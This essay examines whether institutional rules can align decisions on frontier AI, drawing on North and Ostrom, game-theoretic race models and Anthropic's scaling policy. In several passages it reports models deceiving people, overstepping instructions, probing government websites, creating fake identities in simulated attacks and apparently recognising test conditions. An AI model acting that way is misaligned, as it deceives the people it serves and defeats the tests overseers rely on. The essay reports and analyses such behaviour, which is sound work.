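# Whether institutional rules can align collective decisions about advanced AI development

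## What institutional rules are and who decides about advanced AI

Institutional rules are the standing rules, written and unwritten, that determine who may decide what among people who depend on one another, and what happens to those who break the rules. Economists and political scientists have studied them in fisheries, banks, parliaments and medieval trade. Advanced artificial intelligence is a newer case. A handful of companies build it, and their leaders and a few governments decide how fast the work goes, which tests a new system must pass and who may use it. Most of the people affected have no part in those decisions. The question is whether rules such as audits, peer review, term limits and constitutional constraints can make the decisions better reasoned and limit the power of the people who make them.

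One such decision came up in September 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had scored poorly on tests of whether it does what its makers intend, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI dropped the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had also stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had acted in unexpected ways on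 US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected more.

OpenAI seems to have made the release decision alone, though many others had a stake in it. Users promised to switch to its rival Anthropic. Investors had reacted badly to talk of safety problems, and the trailing companies (Google, SpaceXAI and Meta) had strong reasons to release their own models quickly. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's board also had influence because it can replace the chief executive. Jackson agreed with the company's decision but thought the company should not have been the one to make it. A reader replied under the article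 that only a model's creator can decide not to release it, which is roughly true when no rule gives anyone else that power.

### Institutions, organisations, norms and incentives

Economists mostly follow the economic historian Douglass North in using "institution" to mean a set of rules, rather than an organization such as a bank or a university as in everyday English. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) defined institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with each other. He included formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both.

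North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. OpenAI is an organisation, while the corporate law it operates under and the industry's habit of publishing test results with a new model are institutions. Organisations adapt to the rules, and North remarked that where the rules reward piracy, pirate organisations will appear. The distinction is not perfectly clear. Polski and Ostrom, in *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, describe an organisation as a set of institutional arrangements plus people with common goals, and Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, devotes a section to North's statements on the point. The distinction is still useful because a company can replace its chief executive without changing any rules, and the successor then faces the same pressures.

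Those pressures are incentives, meaning what a person stands to gain or lose by a choice. Rules are only one source of incentives. When OpenAI's users threaten to leave, they give the company an incentive to release early, even though no rule is involved. Institutions work by changing such incentives. In *Institutions*, North (1991) describes effective institutions as those that raise the benefits of cooperating or the costs of defecting.

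Norms need a finer distinction, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, working with Sue Crawford, supplied one by breaking rules down into their grammar. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, sets out the scheme, which a single sentence about AI can illustrate:

- "Frontier developers test new models for hacking ability before release." The sentence names the actors, the action and the conditions. Ostrom and Crawford call this a shared strategy. People do it because it suits them.
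- "Frontier developers *must* test new models for hacking ability before release." With the "must" it becomes a norm. People who have taken the norm to heart feel some satisfaction in keeping it and some discomfort in breaking it, and others may think less of those who break it.
- "Frontier developers must test new models for hacking ability before release, *or else the regulator will fine them*." Now it is a rule in the strict sense, because somebody has the job of imposing the penalty.

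McGinnis points out that the regulator in the example also needs a reason to act, which has to come from some further rule, norm or interest.

Much of what governs AI developers is close to the boundary between a norm and a rule. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach this threshold and therefore required stronger safeguards. That requirement is a promise the company made to itself, and no outsider penalizes it for breaking the promise. The framework would become a rule if a law attached a penalty to breaking it.

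### One release decision at three levels

Ostrom and her colleagues also sorted rules by what they govern. Operational rules govern day-to-day decisions. Collective-choice rules determine who may take part in making or changing the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in making or changing the collective-choice rules, and how. In this sense, constitutional rules cover who may make, change and enforce the other rules, and a company, club or family can have them as well as a state.

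Polski and Ostrom give an example from American banking. Until 1994, a bank that wanted to open a branch in another state could study the matter, form a position and hire lobbyists, but it could not open the branch unless that state's legislature had allowed it, because federal law left the question to the states. Congress then changed the law by passing the Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act. It could do so because the US Constitution lets Congress impose rules on the states within certain limits, while no state may make rules for another. Looking only at the banks' decisions would therefore have missed most of what determined them.

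The GPT-6.1 decision went through the same levels. At the operational level, people inside OpenAI decided whether to release the model in October by applying the company's standards to its test scores.

The collective-choice question is who may set those standards. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and has revised it, so it can change the standard it has to meet. Governments also make rules at this level. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs federal agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the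 administration's stance*.

The constitutional question is who decides who writes the standards. Within the company, its charter and corporate law determine who appoints the directors and who may amend the charter. The US Constitution governs the question for the government by dividing power between the president, Congress and the states.

Disputes about AI often shift between levels unnoticed. Jackson objected to the rule, or the lack of one, that left an operational decision to a company, not to the decision itself. McGinnis calls this move level-shifting, in which people who feel that one arena serves them badly take the question to the next. The move may be worthwhile, because Ostrom's school expects people to cooperate more when they choose broad rules than when they settle details, where their immediate self-interest matters more. McGinnis adds that opportunism persists at every level.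 North was more pessimistic and argued that formal rules generally serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to hold GPT-6.1 back. It is much less clear whether it would have needed permission to release the model, because a rule can exist on paper without being followed or enforced. Ostrom's school insists on distinguishing such rules from rules in use, which people do follow and enforce. Polski and Ostrom tell analysts to concentrate on rules in use and to ask who follows each rule, who does not, and why.

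Formally, the American government does not license AI models. Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this clause the most important in the order.

Practice soon diverged from the order's text. The week after Trump signed it, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the measure more broadly, as the withdrawal of public access. Access returned after weeks of negotiation. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request. In July, two people familiar with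 the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest models. A White House official replied that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both statements appear in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story.

In August, the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not make it public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, 2026).

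The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in June, and the description is more credible because the two think tanks have different politics. CNBC's account of July rests on anonymous sources whom the White House contradicted. But the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes, which do not depend on those sources, are enough to show that a company planning a release would be wise to ask the government first.

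The rule the companies are following is harder to identify. Polski and Ostrom define an institution as something "widely understood", and a series of interventions without published criteria hardly fits that definition. Axios, in *AI+ Government*, uses the phrase "shadow AI policy" for steering the industry without ever spelling out the rules. Perhaps the only rule in use is that a developer should consult the White House before releasing a powerful model. Nobody outside the White House can predict what it will then want.

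### What it means for a group's decisions to be aligned

A group's decisions are aligned when its way of deciding passes two tests. The test of judgement is whether the group reads the available evidence correctly and notices when it has been wrong. The test of interests is whether it acts for the people its decisions affect, and not only for those in charge. North gave reasons to expect trouble with both. He argued that people act on incomplete information and often mistaken mental models, and that the feedback they get is typically too weak to correct them. He also argued that formal rules are biased towards the powerful.

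Both tests apply to the procedure and not to any single decision, since a bad procedure will sometimes produce a good decision. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 may be an example. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI judged this model correctly, since its tests found a fault and it acted on them. But on the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the already released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. That casts some doubt on the judgement behind the earlier release. As for interests, withholding GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI money and arguably served the public, but the company could as easily have released it. Jackson notes that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials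 that its agents had accessed government medical data. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next version, came out in November and is again the company's account of its own model.

Groups fail these tests in three main ways. One is a race that nobody wants. Each developer would prefer that all of them slow down, but hurries because it expects the others to hurry. The group fails the test of interests because the outcome serves nobody, even if the participants understand the facts and mean no harm.

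A shared mistake is a failure of judgement in which everyone involved misreads the evidence in the same way, and their agreement makes the error harder to spot. In the British institute's results, GPT-6 Astra often appeared to be aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently outside one. If a company, its auditor and its government all relied on the same simulation, they could all misjudge the model in the same way.

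The remaining failure is the abuse of power, in which those in charge use their position to enrich themselves, stay in office, or gain an advantage over rivals and citizens. They may understand the facts better than anyone else. A government that uses unpublished criteria to choose which firms receive a powerful model has the opportunity to abuse its power in this way, even if it never does.

Preventing one failure can make another more likely, so it matters which failure the rules are meant to prevent. An authority strong enough to stop an AI race is also strong enough to abuse its position, and if it alone interprets the evidence, its mistakes affect everyone.

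Aligning collective decisions about AI is different from making an AI system behave as intended, which is what AI researchers usually mean by "alignment". GPT-6.1's tendency to deceive was a fault in the model, but people at OpenAI decided what to do when they learned of it. A perfectly obedient model would still carry out its owner's bad decisions, and a well-run company can catch a deceptive model and shelve it. The two problems are connected because people deciding about a model can judge it only as well as their tests allow.

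### Who holds which decisions in December 2026

- Chief executives and their senior staff decide when to train, pause and release, and they write the safety frameworks. In practice most operational decisions about frontier models are theirs.
- Boards of directors appoint and dismiss chief executives, and can in principle overrule them. How far they can do so in practice depends on each company's structure.
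- Controlling shareholders choose the board where they exist. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and holder of most of the votes, so the board has little independent hold over him.
- National governments can block or restrict a model in their own territory, as the American government did with Fable 5. Their reach ends with their jurisdiction. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and needed no approval from Washington. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, which leaves each free to decide alone.
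- The European Union, through the European Commission, enforces its AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters. The Commission can fine them and restrict a model's sale there.

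## Why developers may race when each would prefer caution

The heads of the leading AI companies often say they would like to go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, Amodei and 1,170 other employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Three days later, Connor Martin warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling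 for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation for why executives who say they prefer caution might race even if they are sincere, though they may not be sincere.

### One game in two versions

Suppose there are only two developers. Each chooses once whether to be cautious or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for a developer, all things considered.

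| What the two developers do | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races, the other is cautious | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the first version, if its rival is cautious, a developer gets 3 by being cautious too and 5 by racing. If its rival races, the developer gets 0 by being cautious and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a collective action problem, in which parties who each choose what is best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had chosen jointly.

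The second version changes only the payoff for racing alone, which falls to 2 because a reckless win now endangers the winner too. A developer that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious (3 against 2), and one that expects a race still does better by racing (1 against 0). Both being cautious and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, since neither developer can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If a developer thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *p*, caution is worth 3*p* on average and racing 1 + *p*, so caution is better on average only when *p* is above one half. In the first version, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, so it is better at any value of *p*.

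Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on how likely the developers think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates the probability at which one game becomes the other. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the badness of a catastrophe, and *d* the chance that a new system causes one, with a joint pause worth zero. Building alone is then worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*, which is negative once *d* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may be in the trust game.

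An outside reader might not rely heavily on that threshold, and one reader of the essay objected that an executive who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning enormously. The formula also uses the same *d* for everyone. A developer who thinks its own system would carry a 5% risk and its rival's 20% would still want to build alone when the threshold is 10%. Hassabis's answer fits either version, since joint caution beats a joint race in both. It would be more informative to know whether he would carry on in secret once everyone else had stopped.

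### What a rule can change

In the first version, a rule has to change the payoffs. Unless the two developers meet repeatedly and can retaliate, proof that the rival is being cautious only shows a developer that it can get 5 by racing. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. Another way is to reduce the prize. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) discusses one such proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which developers would agree in advance to share a large part of any enormous profit with society. If a lone racer had to give away 3 of its 5, the first version would become the second.

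In the trust game, once both developers expect joint caution, they will keep to it without outside enforcement, because either would be worse off by breaking it. A rule can help by showing each developer what the other is doing, or by changing what each expects the other to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, while progress at the frontier risks a disaster that ends all profits. A firm continues as long as its proportional gain in profit is larger than the disaster rate. Rivalry raises the risk that firms will accept. In one example, firms that split the market evenly whatever they do would stop at a disaster rate of 0.3 per unit of time, but equally advanced firms competing for market share would continue up to 0.8.

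If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. An inspector who could quickly confirm that a rival's training run had ended would therefore be useful even without the power to punish.

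It is harder for a rule to change what firms believe about each other. Fudenberg and Koh next consider firms that each suspect the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The firms race until disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster information can do harm because each firm may then wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

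### The race argument and its weak points

The argument that developers will race whatever they would prefer has four premises:

1. Being first is worth a great deal.
2. Safety work costs speed.
3. A catastrophe would fall on everyone, including developers who took care.
4. Nobody can bind themselves, so nobody can rely on a rival's promise to slow down.

If all four conditions hold, a developer that slows down alone gives up the prize and still faces the danger. Anthropic has used this argument to justify a change in its safety policy.

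The value of being first depends on how long a lead lasts. Leads seem to be short, judging by how soon Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 largely caught up with its American rivals. The usual reply is that a lead could become permanent once AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and the signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to that point. Going second also has advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. It also found that premature releases become more likely as firms' technologies become more alike, which is a concern because AI developers all use much the same methods.

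Developers don't all face the same pressure to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fall behind turn to unsafe development. A slowdown that the leaders endorse may therefore depend on the companies trailing them.

The idea that safety work slows development has better support, though mostly from reasoning rather than measurement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. But some safety work also improves the product. Few customers want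 a model that deceives them or oversteps its instructions, problems OpenAI found in GPT-6.1.

Experiments on AI races can't measure how large the trade-off between safety and speed is, because their designers set it in the rules. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses, a safe move costs money and advances a player one step, while an unsafe move advances them one and a half. A real case gives a rough figure. The safety report on GPT-6.2 came out about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due, so caution seems to have delayed OpenAI by roughly that long.

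Investors tend to doubt that an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports that Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, expects AI failures to resemble the one at CrowdStrike, a software company whose faulty update wiped out much of its own market value. If Malek is right, careful developers are safe from their rivals' mistakes and have less reason to race. But some harms fall mainly on people outside the company, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

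The premise that the danger is shared also works against the argument's conclusion. It gives developers a reason to race, because a developer's own caution can't protect it. But it also makes a reckless win less attractive, which is what turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust. Someone who thinks the danger is very large should expect developers to have trouble trusting one another, but shouldn't expect them to cheat on an agreement they can see all the others keeping.

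In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI researcher Irving (2026) thinks the argument about binding oneself overlooks the option of a temporary pause. One company could stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed, so it would be exposed to the worst payoff only for a while. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, because it would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. OpenAI did halt training twice in three months on its own. But a halt does not amount to a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser either cannot break it or would be worse off for breaking it.

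### Why more competitors can mean less safety

Formal models of the AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

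Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is, and that one of the *n* teams reduces its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, the risk of disaster is higher by *ε*, so it also loses *ε*/*n*. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

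When *μ* (the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety) and *e* (the enmity between teams) are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk rises because, as teams join, the gain from cutting corners stays the same, but each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter. Halving *e* lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Raising *μ* also lowers the risk, so it depends partly on how much safety precautions slow development, which is uncertain.

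Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises from 50% to 67% for two teams if each knows the other's capability, because the leader cuts its safety margin when a rival is close behind. Fudenberg and Koh's seemingly opposite result involves a different kind of information. Their firms can respond when they learn that a rival has stopped, whereas Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and choose only once. A rule that makes developers publish their latest test scores could therefore speed up a race, while a rule about reporting pauses would slow it down.

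*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds industry structure to the problem. In its model, firms believe that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable, and each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm regardless of which one caused it. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and with a higher risk of doom. The reason may be the one in the 2013 model, that a firm's spending on safety is useful only if that firm wins.

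When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, doom is worth −20 to everyone, and the chance of doom is 40%. Building AGI alone is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so a firm would rather nobody built it. But if a rival is going ahead, staying out is worth −8, because the firm still faces the risk of doom but has no chance of winning. Joining, with an even chance of winning, is worth −5. Joining remains the better choice even if the extra competition raises the risk of doom to 50%. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that firms would do this "because other firms are racing." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic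 Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two evenly matched players, representing the United States and China.

These invented payoffs have the same structure as the trust game, because both firms would choose to stay out if each were sure the other would too. They also make the executives' calls for regulation easier to believe. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

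Limiting firms' resources, for example by restricting access to computing power, can backfire. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. When there are few, the extra resources let them invest in safety as well as speed, and the risk falls. Above a critical number of firms, the risk rises. A cap on computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, although this would also concentrate power. It is hard to know whether today's industry is above the critical number, which depends on how much its leaders value winning and how likely they think doom is.

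The model also gives a reason to think promises can help. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. However, it is difficult for a firm to make such a commitment convincing.

### Pledges with penalties for breaking them

Han and colleagues studied a two-player race in which developers can choose whether to make a binding pledge. In each round, a safe developer gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at a faster speed, *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they tie. An unsafe winner may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

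When unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (*s* = 1.5), the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 33% (1 − 1/*s*), two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones, because the extra speed makes up for the occasional disaster. If it is above about 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)), developers learn to be safe without any rule. Between these thresholds, developers face a dilemma in which both would do better by being safe but tend to act unsafely.

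In one simulation, 100 players copied whichever strategies did well. When players could punish all unsafe behaviour by slowing the offender down, at little loss to themselves, they suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and worth taking. Regulators could avoid this by punishing only where the risk is high, but they would have to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology they usually don't.

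Voluntary pledges avoided the problem. Two players could agree to be safe, and only those who broke the agreement faced a penalty. At low risk, most players refused to pledge and openly took the risk. In much of the dilemma range, the successful strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge if the other player had also pledged, punish cheats, and race against anyone who refused. Because these players raced against those who refused, refusing brought no advantage over them. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties. When punishing a cheat also reduced the punisher's own payoff, some players signed and then cheated.

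The model gives less reason for hope about the largest dangers, because it assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. Under that assumption, some unsafe development is good for the group, and developers who refuse to pledge can go unpunished. If a disaster hit everyone, as in the other models, an honest refusal would still endanger those who had signed, and racing against the refuser would add to the danger. The penalty also requires someone who can slow a rival developer down. A government might do this by restricting a company's models or its supply of chips, but a competitor would find it much harder.

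## When a promise binds the one who makes it

A promise of restraint may suit a company when it makes the promise but not when the promise falls due. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants a flood plain to stay empty, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Builders expect the government to protect any houses once they are standing, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. The government's aims have not changed and nothing unforeseeable has happened, but the plan that was best when it was announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

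The government loses because the builders can predict what it will do. If it had been unable to build dams, the flood plain would have stayed empty. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing whatever looks best at each moment.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied how people give up options on purpose. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. He could not untie himself, and the crew had wax in their ears so the song could not tempt them. Elster was more sceptical about politics in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he pointed out that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their opponents and successors, not themselves.

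Three questions help to test whether a promise is a credible commitment:

- **Who can amend it?** If the promiser can rewrite the promise alone, it may last only as long as it is convenient.
- **Who can enforce it?** Somebody other than the promiser has to be able to notice a breach, and needs both the power and a reason to act.
- **What would a breach cost?** The cost matters only in comparison with the cost of keeping the promise, which may rise over time.

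### How England's kings became better borrowers

Lending to an English king was risky before 1688. The Stuart kings imposed forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million he owed to London bankers. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, made the Crown's promises believable.

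After the revolution, the king could not tax or suspend laws without Parliament, where many of the government's creditors and their allies sat. Parliament also gained control over spending and earmarked particular taxes for the interest on particular loans. The Act of Settlement (1701) ended the king's power to dismiss judges at will. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. If he defaulted anyway, Parliament could cut off his money, and James's overthrow had shown that a king could also lose his throne.

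North and Weingast's main evidence is how much people then lent the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest rates on the debt fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh disputed this account in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, jumped with wars and political unrest, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European states whose rulers faced weaker limits. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

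High rates don't prove that the reforms failed. A government that is at war and borrowing many times more than before will pay more for its loans, whatever its constitution. Lenders also had reason to fear that James's family would return and disown the debt. But rates that fell to 3% some forty years later are weak evidence for the effect of laws passed in 1689. David Stasavage's *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) finds that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closer to its creditors, were in control. The settlement probably made default harder. Lenders still seem to have waited to see who would run Parliament and whether it would keep paying, while AI developers are asking to be trusted much sooner.

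### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to meet those requirements.

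Some details gave the promise substance. Anthropic would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months. It set the tests to give warning early, leaving room for a sixfold increase before the danger point. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a sensible answer to time inconsistency because it lowers the cost of keeping the promise later.

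However, Anthropic could amend the policy by itself. Its board of directors approved changes after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, but the trust could not veto them. The same procedure applies today. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

Some of the changes eased requirements shortly before they would have taken effect. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It withdrew that kind of commitment in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it first put the level 3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not call for protection against such insiders, and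 it may have been right. But a company looking for reasons to relax a standard as the deadline approached would have behaved the same way.

No outsider could enforce the pause either. An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversaw compliance. Version 2.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, added a roughly annual third-party review, limited to whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. At the same time, the company lengthened the interval between tests to six months and disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests that it had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Disclosing so small a delay suggests good faith, but nobody outside the company could have penalised a serious breach. METR, the non-profit that helped to develop the idea of such policies, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023)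 that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks.

Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic meets that duty with a separate document. The state can now enforce these frameworks, but a company can still change its own if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

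A breach would therefore have mainly harmed the company's reputation. That harm can be substantial for a company that competes for a few thousand sought-after researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. But the promise became harder to keep as the company's models approached the upper levels, where the safeguards were most difficult to provide and a pause might have been long.

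### How the exception grew

Anthropic's 2023 policy had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". The company could imagine loosening its limits if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments. A footnote ruled out a much more likely excuse, that another company already had a dangerous model. Anthropic would not count rivals' models when judging how much risk its own models added.

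A year later, a footnote in version 2.0 allowed nearly the opposite. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the total risk. It would still have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The exception now covered ordinary competition, yet version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

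Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Once AI can dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, for instance, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that not even a leading state could steal or misuse its models. Anthropic itself plans security research, central records of its development work, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on risk. The company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

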